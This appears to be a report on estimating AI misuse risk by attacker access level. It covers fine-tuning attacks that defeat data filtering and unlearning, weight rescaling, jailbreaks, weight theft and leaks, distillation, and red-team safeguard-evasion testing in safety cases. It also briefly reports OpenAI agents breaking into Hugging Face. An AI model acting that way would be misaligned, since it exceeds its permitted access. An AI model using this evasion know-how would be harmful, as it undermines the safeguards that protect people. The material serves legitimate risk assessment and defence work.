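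Filtering also didn't stop O'Brien and colleagues' models from answering dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence, circuit breaking, stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could also just read it, so the model may add little.

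They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime. Light filtering may have little effect even on knowledge. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no effect on its biology scores.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the main *Deep Ignorance* result. Two sets of weights can give identical answers to every input and still learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights in the published models, which cost almost nothing and left their answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on biology questions for 293 steps:

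| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's resistance comes from how its weights happen to be scaled, and that filtering may have little or no effect. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because rescaling closed the whole gap on the training questions but only about 60% of the gap on new ones. With three runs per model, the remaining six-point gap could be chance or a real effect of filtering. Their attack was also much shorter than the 10,000-step attack and used questions instead of scientific papers.

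Still, the experiment shows that the number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs can be a poor measure of safety, because an attacker may be able to lower that number with little effort before starting. An evaluator should let testers prepare the weights however they like and count that effort toward their budget.

Stronger methods may still raise the cost of an attack. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. Matching an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did with filtering alone. A 20-fold increase would raise the cost of the $170 attack to $3,400, which a serious criminal could still easily afford. The same increase may not apply to that attack, because the model in *DETER* had only 1 billion parameters.

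### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered the training data for a much larger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed security-related data from two later stages of training and kept general coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

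Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot tested the effect. The model gets the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
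| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model could not do, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker might make up the difference with a few more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, 81% success within three attempts would mean a success rate of about 42% per attempt, and by its fifth attempt the released model would exceed the 90.5% success rate from before the cuts. Some tasks are probably much harder than others, so it could take more than five attempts.

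Neither score for K3.1 Pro comes from a copy that an attacker has fine-tuned on hacking data. The 81% is therefore a lower bound for someone with the weights, and measuring how much further the score could rise would require a test like OpenAI's.

K3's example suggests that further training can sometimes greatly improve a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. Someone who had judged K3 by its 33.3% would have greatly underestimated how much more training could improve it, although few attackers could afford as much training as Moonshot.

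Kimi K3's refusals gave little protection even without fine-tuning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The British and American government testers switched off the safeguards of the closed American models they compared it with, to compare only the models' abilities. Those models did considerably better than K3, but their ordinary users would have faced safeguards that K3's users did not.

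### Testing with more access than attackers have

Weight access can also help an evaluator estimate the risk from attackers who have only a chat window. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model are likely to miss problems. With the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internals and fine-tune it. Documents about its training and the developer's tests can show them where to look for problems.

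Extra access cannot lower the true failure rate, so the true rate for an attacker who can change the weights and send any input is an upper bound on the rate for a chat user. But fine-tuning tests give only a lower bound on that attacker's true rate, so a chat user might still find an input that causes failure more often than any of the tests did.

Che and colleagues tested how often this happens on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with the eight unlearning methods. They compared fine-tuning attacks with five attacks that change only the input. The best fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. They repeated the comparison with a private input attack that came from the UK's AI Security Institute and that the researchers who prepared the defences had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65.

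For new attacks, the supposed upper bound was too low about one time in 13. The rate could be quite different for other models, because all 65 versions came from one small model and many were successive stages of the same training run. An evaluator can use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate, but not as a guarantee.

It may also be far too cautious. These are some of Che and colleagues' WMDP-Bio scores, where random guessing would get 25%. The last column covers attacks that change either the weights or the model's internal activity:

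| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

In the first row, an input attack beat every attack on the model itself, so the bound failed for the original model. In the second row, the best input attack scored barely above random guessing, while the bound was 66%. Low scores on this test are also hard to interpret, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46%. A rise from 28% to 38% may therefore not mean that a model has recovered any knowledge.

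Whether a bound is too loose depends on the decision. Suppose a company will offer a chat service only if attackers can't push its WMDP-Bio score above 40%. A bound of 36% would support offering the service, though an input attack might do better. A bound of 66% would not be enough to decide, because the highest score a chat user could reach might be 30% or 60%.

For refusals, the bound is almost always too loose to help. Fine-tuning can make nearly any model comply, so the bound is close to 100% however long a chat user would need to get the same result. The bound is much more useful for testing whether a model is able to do a dangerous task. If a well-funded team fine-tunes a model for the task and it still can't do it, a chat user is unlikely to succeed either. The evaluator would still need to show that the team tried hard enough and that a chat user couldn't supply the missing knowledge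 in the prompt.

When the bound is too loose, an evaluator can give testers less extra access, for example by switching off the outside filters but leaving the weights alone, or by allowing fine-tuning only on harmless text. Che and colleagues found that the results of fine-tuning on harmless text, and of deleting some of the less important weights, rose and fell with the success of the institute's private attack. Harmful fine-tuning was usually more successful than that attack, but it was a weaker guide to which models the attack would break.

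An evaluator could use the milder tests to predict the failure rate for chat users and the harsher ones to set a cautious upper limit. The evaluator would need to repeat both for each kind of harm. When Che and colleagues switched to a different biology test from the institute, the results of most attacks were of little use in predicting how the model would do on it.

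## How to combine the access levels into one risk estimate

A company may have separate failure rates for attackers with chat, API access and the weights, and still need to know how likely a typical attacker is to succeed. It can average the rates, giving each access level a share equal to the proportion of attackers who get that far:

P(fail) = sum over access levels a of P(highest access obtained = a) × P(fail | a, b)

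Here is an invented example. The attackers are serious, meaning that they will put real effort into causing the failure.

| Highest access obtained | Share of attackers | Success rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 90% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| Automated API | 8% | 40% | 3.2 points |
| Full weights | 2% | 99% | 2.0 points |
| All serious attackers | 100% | | 9.7% |

The total is nearly double the chat rate, even though 90% of attackers have only chat access. If the share of attackers with the weights rose by 18 points to 20%, and the chat-only share fell by the same amount to 72%, the total would be 0.72 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.99, or about 27%.

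The total is therefore very sensitive to the smallest share in the table, that of attackers with the weights. Halving the chat failure rate would lower the total by 2.25 points, but an increase of about 2.3 points in that share would cancel the reduction.

The rows have to describe the same failure event. The 99% is the probability of getting past the model's refusals. If the event is harmful help that works, and the model can give such help only 30% of the time, the last row contributes 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.0.

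Some attackers have no single highest access level, because the levels are only partly ordered. For example, an attacker who can both plant text and rehearse through an API account needs a separate row. The budget b should also differ between rows, since people who get the weights probably have more money and skill than the average chat user.

### Estimating the chance of theft

A provider can use its own records to estimate what shares of attackers have chat and API access, for example by checking which route banned accounts used. These records leave out attackers it failed to catch. The share with access to the weights is harder to estimate because it depends on events that are rare or have never happened.

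The most detailed public source on such events is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It also sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each group. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, gives the resources that go with each group:

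| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
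| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

RAND's experts scored how feasible each kind of attack was for each group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Multiplying these scores together would not give a probability of theft, because each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. The experts also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never got them.

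Dean's version of the levels is easier to use. A company has reached a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching group to steal the weights within two months. If group g makes n_g independent attempts, each with probability q_g of success, then

P(theft) = 1 − product over groups g of (1 − q_g)^(n_g)

Suppose a company at SL3 faces three attempts a year by crime syndicates, each with a 5% chance of success, and one attempt by a state agency with a 30% chance. The chance of theft within the year is 1 − 0.95³ × 0.7, or about 40%. Without the state agency's attempt, it would be about 14%. The result depends most on the 30% figure, which is invented, and the company's SL3 rating is of little use in estimating it.

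Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, so expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. RAND also warns against judging states by the full cost of an attack, because a state that has already paid to develop a hacking tool can reuse it for much less.

Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at about SL2 in December 2024, mainly because around 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights, and that Google might be at SL3. Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), later aimed to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups and its own employees. The policy covered state-sponsored attackers only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. The review criticises Anthropic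 for not setting a numerical threshold, which an evaluator would need for q_g.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Engineers have since started to work out what it would require. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI companies and government partners, sets out requirements for security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a purpose-built building with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. These are plans, so an evaluator should credit a company only for the parts it has built.

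One attacker can steal the weights without other attackers getting them. For example, a state might steal a model for its own research and guard the copy closely. If the chance of theft is 40% and the chance that a stolen copy then reaches criminals is 10%, the chance that criminals get the weights this way is 4%.

### Leaks, insiders and restricted releases

According to Bengio and colleagues, no thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that theft is rare. Suppose the record covers ten companies for three years each. By the rule of three, no thefts in 30 company-years gives an upper bound of about 10% on each company's annual risk of theft. If only one theft in four became public, the bound would rise to 40%. Many thefts could stay secret, because most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years, according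 to RAND.

More recent evidence is also unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken OpenAI weights. The chance that they did so could be higher, because a theft might remain unconfirmed.

People with permission to hold a model have already leaked models. RAND knows of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that leaked and could not be recovered, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers and Mistral with early customers, so nobody had to break into either company, and a risk estimate based only on hacking would have left out both leaks.

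Employees pose a similar risk. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of staff with access to a leading American company's secrets are passing them to a foreign state, a rate based loosely on spying in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, if each person's chance of being a spy is independent, the chance of at least one spy is over 99% among 1,000 people and 14% among 30. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than the low tens of people to have access, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

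A spy also has to get the files out. Dean estimates that stealing a leading model would take about 2 terabytes of data transfer a month. That is less than 0.8 megabytes a second, which an ordinary home connection could carry, so a company would have to limit or closely watch its outgoing traffic to stop a slow theft. It would also have to find every copy of the weights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

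Restricting a model to vetted customers lowers the share of attackers who can use it, but not to zero. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices.

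The outsiders could use the model, but there is no sign that they got its weights. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems, so this case belongs in the API row of the table. The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the vetted companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. If 2,000 people each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%. If each person's chance were 1 in 10,000, it would still be 18%.

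API access can also give an attacker something close to a copy of the model through *distillation*, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, six Chinese companies distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. An attacker can remove the copy's refusals, but the copy may lack some of the original's abilities. Distilled copies need their own row, with a success rate measured on a similar copy.

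RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* considers another indirect route, in which someone who learns how a company trains its models may be able to build a comparable model without stealing any weights. A short conversation can be enough to pass on some of these methods. Few attackers could afford the training, so this route matters mainly for estimates that include states and large companies as attackers.

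### One leak gives everyone the weights

The table treats the 2% of attackers with the weights as if each had obtained a copy separately. In practice, a single public leak would give a copy to anyone who wanted one. The estimate should then include the leak as a scenario s that changes the shares for all attackers at once:

P(fail) = sum over scenarios s of P(s) × [sum over access levels a of P(a | s) × P(fail | a, b)]

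Suppose there is a 2% chance of a public leak. Without a leak, 92% of attackers have chat and 8% have an API, so 7.8% of them succeed. After a leak, all of them have the weights and 99% succeed. The average is 0.98 × 7.8% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 9.6%, almost the same as before. But the two models give very different forecasts for 100 attackers:

| | Each attacker has a separate 2% chance of getting the weights | 2% chance of a public leak |
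|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Chance that at least one attacker has the weights | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that more than half the attackers succeed | Almost zero | 2% |

The first model would greatly overestimate the risk of a disaster that only an attacker with the weights could cause. Someone planning police or hospital capacity for incidents would miss the worst case.

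A realistic estimate needs at least three scenarios: no theft, a theft that the thief keeps private, and a public leak. Open release is a fourth scenario, though the developer may already know whether and when it will happen. Published jailbreaks have a similar effect on chat users.

### How access changes over a model's life

Developers often release a model in stages, and each stage changes the shares. Suppose a company gives vetted customers access for three months, sells general access for 21 months, and then publishes the weights. With the success rates from the first example, the estimate changes as follows:

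| Period | Access among serious attackers | P(fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | 95% none, 5% API | 2% |
| Months 4–24 | 90% chat, 10% API | 8.5% |
| Months 25–36 | 100% weights | 99% |

If attackers are equally active in every month, the average over three years is about 38%. A company that never revised its first-month estimate would still be quoting 2%.

A 3% yearly chance of theft also adds up to about 14% over five years. Withdrawing the model from sale does not undo a theft. The yearly rate is unlikely to stay constant. Dean expected American companies to improve their security during 2026, but also expected states to try harder to steal models as they became more valuable. In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027.

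An estimate should state the period it covers and the events that would require a new estimate, such as a wider release, the launch of a fine-tuning service or a security breach. The success rates also need updating.

### Opponents who choose where to strike

Some risk analysts object to putting probabilities on what attackers will do at all. They developed the argument in a dispute over terrorism, where the US Department of Homeland Security used the formula

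risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds. In the average over access levels, the shares are similar to threat, and P(fail | a, b) corresponds to vulnerability.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) points out that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a system is vulnerable on half of all days and secure on the rest, and an attacker strikes on half of all days. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of a successful attack on a given day. But an attacker who can tell when the system is vulnerable will strike only on those days, so the true chance is 50%.

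Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that an estimate can change an attacker's behaviour, whereas a forecast does not affect an earthquake. For example, if a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacker would then pick the third, making the ranking wrong. Another attacker might choose whatever the defender ranks first, so any ranking would correctly predict the attack.

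Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A success kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can cut this to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. These are the expected deaths implied by their figures:

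| What the attacker can find out first | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes that the attacker knows nothing more will protect only against B. But if the attacker can test B and finds that it won't work, they will switch to A. Attackers on AI systems can often run such tests, for example by rehearsing on their own account or an open model.

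Past success rates can mislead as well. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attack A has succeeded 46% of the time and attack B only 11%, so A looks like the greater danger. Separating the attackers by skill reverses the ranking:

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
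| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack A looks more effective than attack B only because elite attackers used it more often. If the defender blocks A and everyone switches to B, the success rate roughly doubles for both elite and other attackers. A provider could make the same mistake by comparing the recorded success rates of chat and API attackers, because skilled attackers may prefer the API.

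Blocking one route can also raise the total in the first example if attackers switch to another. Suppose the company makes its chat product perfectly safe. If no attackers switched routes, the total would fall from 9.7% to 5.2%. If one in ten chat attackers switched to the API and did as well as those already using it, the total would be 8.8%. If one in four switched, it would be about 14%, higher than before the improvement. The people who switched might be less skilled than existing API attackers, so 8.8% and 14% are probably overestimates, but 5.2% is an underestimate if anyone switches.

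Some risk analysts accept the formula. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) calls treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence "philosophically suitable". Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula's use, replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answer in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have.

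A forecasting model can look accurate while missing the events that matter. One crisis-warning system could nearly reach its 80% accuracy target by always predicting no change, but it would then miss the start of every conflict. Likewise, a forecaster who predicts each year that nobody will steal a leading model's weights will be right until the first theft.

The objection applies more strongly to the shares than to the conditional failure probabilities. P(fail | a, b) is already a maximum over the attacker's plans, so it accounts for an attacker who chooses the best plan for a given kind of access. It does not account for the attacker's choice of which access to seek, or whether to attack at all. Those choices determine the shares, and they can change as soon as the defender acts.

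### Which method suits which decision

The average works best for frequent failures that each do limited harm, such as small frauds by many unconnected people. A company can check the shares against its records each month and use the total to decide how many investigators to hire. A wrong estimate costs the company some money, and it can correct the estimate the next month.

The formula is also useful when people disagree about the chance of theft. Suppose the company in the first example will launch its product only if P(fail) is below 15%. If x is the share of attackers who have the weights, and we subtract x from the chat group's share, P(fail) is 0.078 + 0.94x, which reaches 15% at x = 7.7%. People who estimate x at 1% and at 5% can then agree to launch. If their estimates are 1% and 20%, the company should report the whole range of P(fail), from about 9% to 27%, and acknowledge that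 the calculation has not settled whether to launch.

A *game-theoretic* model is better for choosing between safeguards. Cox recommends a two-level version, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. Suppose attackers can choose among three routes:

| Route | Chance of getting access | Chance of success with access | Overall |
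|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| API | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Stealing the weights | 3% | 99% | 3% |

An attacker who knows these figures and ignores costs will choose the API. Halving the chat failure rate would therefore not reduce this attacker's chance of success, although it would lower the average by 2.25 points. Cutting the API failure rate from 40% to 10% would reduce that chance from 36% to 9%. If the API rate fell below about 5.6%, the attacker would switch to chat, and the company would have to improve both to reduce the risk further.

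To use this model, the defender must know what attackers want, what each route requires of them and how much they know. When the defender doesn't know these things, Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*. The defender lists the possibilities that fit the evidence and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. In the two-plan example, defending against B alone could lead to 342,000 expected deaths, while defending against both leads to at most 144,000. The defender can therefore choose to defend against both without guessing how much research the attacker will do.

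An evaluator whose readers face different attackers can leave out the shares and report a failure rate for each access level and budget. A bank and a school using the same model could then apply their own shares. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* similarly asks experts how likely a damaging worm would be if the ability to develop powerful exploits became widely available, so the experts don't have to agree on whether that would happen. Conditional rates are also better for comparing two versions of a model, since a guess about theft could otherwise hide a real difference between them. But a company can't use these rates to decide whether to launch until someone decides which attackers matter.

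When a decision can't be reversed, or a failure could kill many people, it is safest to use the failure rate at the worst plausible access level. A developer who plans to publish the weights should, from the start, use the rate for attackers who have them. A developer of a closed model should do the same unless it can make a good case that its security will keep the weights from the attackers it is worried about.

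It is hard to decide which attackers are plausible. If the list always includes a state willing to spend $1 billion, the worst access level will be full weights for almost every closed model, and better chat safeguards will never affect the decision. The developer can narrow the list by asking who would want to cause the particular failure. A state might steal a model to copy its abilities but have no interest in using it for petty fraud. A terrorist group might want help with a biological weapon but be unable to steal the weights, though the developer would still have to consider whether someone else might leak them.

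## How to state and review the estimate in a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a whole system and breaks it into smaller claims that someone can check. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result or an expert's judgement, and also rests on assumptions that the writers accept without testing. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, and AI researchers have borrowed the format.

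The company with the AI invoice checker might claim that an outside fraudster who sends three invoices has less than a 5% chance of getting one approved. The evidence would be a test with skilled testers, and one assumption would be that the fraudster has never seen the approval rules. If a former employee posts the rules online, the test result no longer supports the claim, even though the result is still accurate.

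### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help people cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant with safeguards adds no more than a threshold amount, T, to expected annual harm, measured for example in deaths or money.

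The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to evade. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests like those a real attacker would make, and testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each tester's results form a *safeguard evasion cost curve*, which shows how many requests the tester had fulfilled after a given amount of time. A tester who needs 40 hours for the first request and five minutes for each of the next 50 has probably found a universal jailbreak, while one who needs ten hours for every request has not.

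The testers have several advantages over a real attacker. They are experts at evading safeguards, they know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and they can attempt the requests in any order. They earn bonuses for success, and they own no shares in the company because a shareholder might prefer to find nothing.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their totals for each ban. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a new account takes 30 hours to get, a tester who would have been banned four times in 20 hours of work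 has an adjusted total of 140 hours.

The test also needs to adjust for patching. The developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update, while a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the filters whenever a tester has obtained answers to three requests.

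### The uplift model

The next step is to estimate how many attackers the extra effort would put off. Clymer and colleagues use an *uplift model*, which needs two more curves. The *time-cost curve*, p(t), gives the probability that an attempt to cause the harm succeeds after the attacker has spent time t on it. The *willingness-to-pay distribution* shows how long attackers persist before giving up. Then

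yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average of p(t) over how long attackers persist

The uplift is this risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The paper's printed formula for the second quantity contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

Safeguards affect the result by slowing the attacker down. Suppose an attacker makes Q useful requests a day with the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra days. Then

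p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each success causes $100 million of damage. For every month of useful work with the assistant, an attacker spends three more months evading safeguards. An attacker who persists for 12 months therefore gets only as far as they would have in three months without safeguards.

| How long the attacker persists | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
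|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 20% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.075% | 2.28% | 0.25% |

The expected damage is $7.5 million a year without the assistant and $25 million with the protected version, so the uplift is $17.5 million. If the threshold T is $20 million, the developer can launch. But if 10% of attackers persist for a year instead of 5%, and 65% give up after a month, the uplift rises to $27.5 million, which is above the threshold. The developer's testers can't settle which figure is right, because the estimate of how long attackers persist comes from a survey of experts.

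Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that the number of attempts is fixed. If a capable assistant encouraged more people to try, the model would not include the increase. Another is that attackers make the same requests as they would without safeguards, however long this takes. If the safeguards cause long delays, the equation could then give attackers a lower chance of success than they would have with no assistant. Real attackers would stop using the assistant at that point, so the developer should never set the protected curve below the no-assistant curve.

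### Acting before the risk crosses the threshold

The estimate can go out of date on the day someone publishes a jailbreak. In the example, a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless would raise the uplift from $17.5 million to about $220 million a year. The invented developer therefore follows three policies:

1. It tests the assistant before release and launches only if the estimated risk is below T.
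2. It keeps testing after release. Testers may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as attackers could.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed T, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

Clymer and colleagues check the one-month limit with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. In their example, the yearly risk takes three months to cross T because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and warn that it would be too long for harms that take a few days. They also say a case like theirs is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

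### Who the example leaves out

The attackers in this case are novices with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the relevant field. They use the assistant through the developer's service, and an attempt counts only if they spend more than two weeks on it. The estimate excludes the risk from trained biologists, well-funded groups and anyone who holds the weights. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant could not raise the risk above T through any of these attackers, based on expert judgement about the results of capability tests.

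The case deals with theft just as briefly. Its evidence that the safeguards will stay in place includes a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. In the $17.5 million example, suppose there is a 2% chance that a public leak gives attackers the unprotected model at the start of the year. The expected uplift is 0.98 × $17.5 million + 0.02 × $220.5 million, or about $21.6 million, which is over the threshold. The policy of restricting access within a month would not affect a leaked copy.

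None of this makes the example wrong for the attackers it covers, but quoting its conclusion as "misuse risk is below T" leaves out the conditions it depends on.

### Wording a conditional claim

The form for describing an attacker already records access, knowledge, budget, the failure event and the chance of being caught. A claim in a safety case also needs a probability with its uncertainty, the test behind it, and the events that would make it void. In full, it might read:

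> An attacker gets usable instructions for at least 41% of harmful requests (95% interval 32% to 51%) if they have an ordinary API account, have read published jailbreaks but not the system prompt, and can make 200 queries per request without being banned. Three experienced testers measured this in October on 100 requests, using a search that revised its prompts after each reply. The claim expires on January 31, or earlier if the company changes the model or its filters, or if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the model.

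The interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests the testers used, so 51% is not an upper limit on the risk.

Companies more often publish something like "our model resists 99% of attacks". Suppose the invented company behind that sentence ran 50 published jailbreaks on each of 200 harmful requests through its chat window, and 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded. The 99% is accurate as a share of attempts. But the 100 successes were spread over 24 requests, so an attacker who tries all 50 jailbreaks gets a harmful answer to 12% of requests. With the API test added, the claim becomes:

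| Access level | Failure rate | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Unknown | No test of the company's agent | Not applicable |
| Chat only, 50 published jailbreaks | At least 12% of requests (interval 8% to 17%) | 200 requests, fixed attacks | New filters; a new public jailbreak |
| Automated API, 200 queries | At least 41% of requests (interval 32% to 51%) | 100 requests, adaptive search | New filters; a new model version; higher rate limits |
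| Extended API | Unknown, but no lower than for the automated API | No test with output scores or a custom system prompt | Not applicable |
| Fine-tuning API | Unknown; the company does not offer one | None | The launch of a fine-tuning service |
| Full weights | Unknown; assume that attackers can remove refusals | No test of what the model can do after fine-tuning | A theft, leak or open release |

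The top row needs its own failure event, such as the agent sending a user's files to a stranger. The lower limit in the fourth row holds only if both kinds of API use the same model and filters.

A company should write "unknown" for a rate it hasn't measured, because readers tend to treat a blank as zero. It can still use the unknown rate in a calculation by letting it range from 0% to 100%. Suppose 90% of serious attackers have chat access, 8% have the API and 2% have the weights, and the rate for the weights is unknown. The total is then about 14% if that rate is 0% and 16% if it is 100%, so the missing test hardly affects it. If 30% of attackers had the weights, the total could vary by 30 percentage points, and the company should run the test before deciding anything.

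### What official guidance and company frameworks ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five voluntary steps, which Clymer and colleagues follow. A developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including which attacker and harm they address. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep testing them after release, and argues that all this is sufficient.

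The institute defines misuse safeguards as measures that prevent *users* from getting harmful information or actions from a system. The principles therefore don't cover an outsider who plants text for an honest user's agent to read, or a thief who runs the stolen weights privately. In the first step, the developer also chooses which attacker to consider, so it can follow all five steps while testing only against novices, provided it says so.

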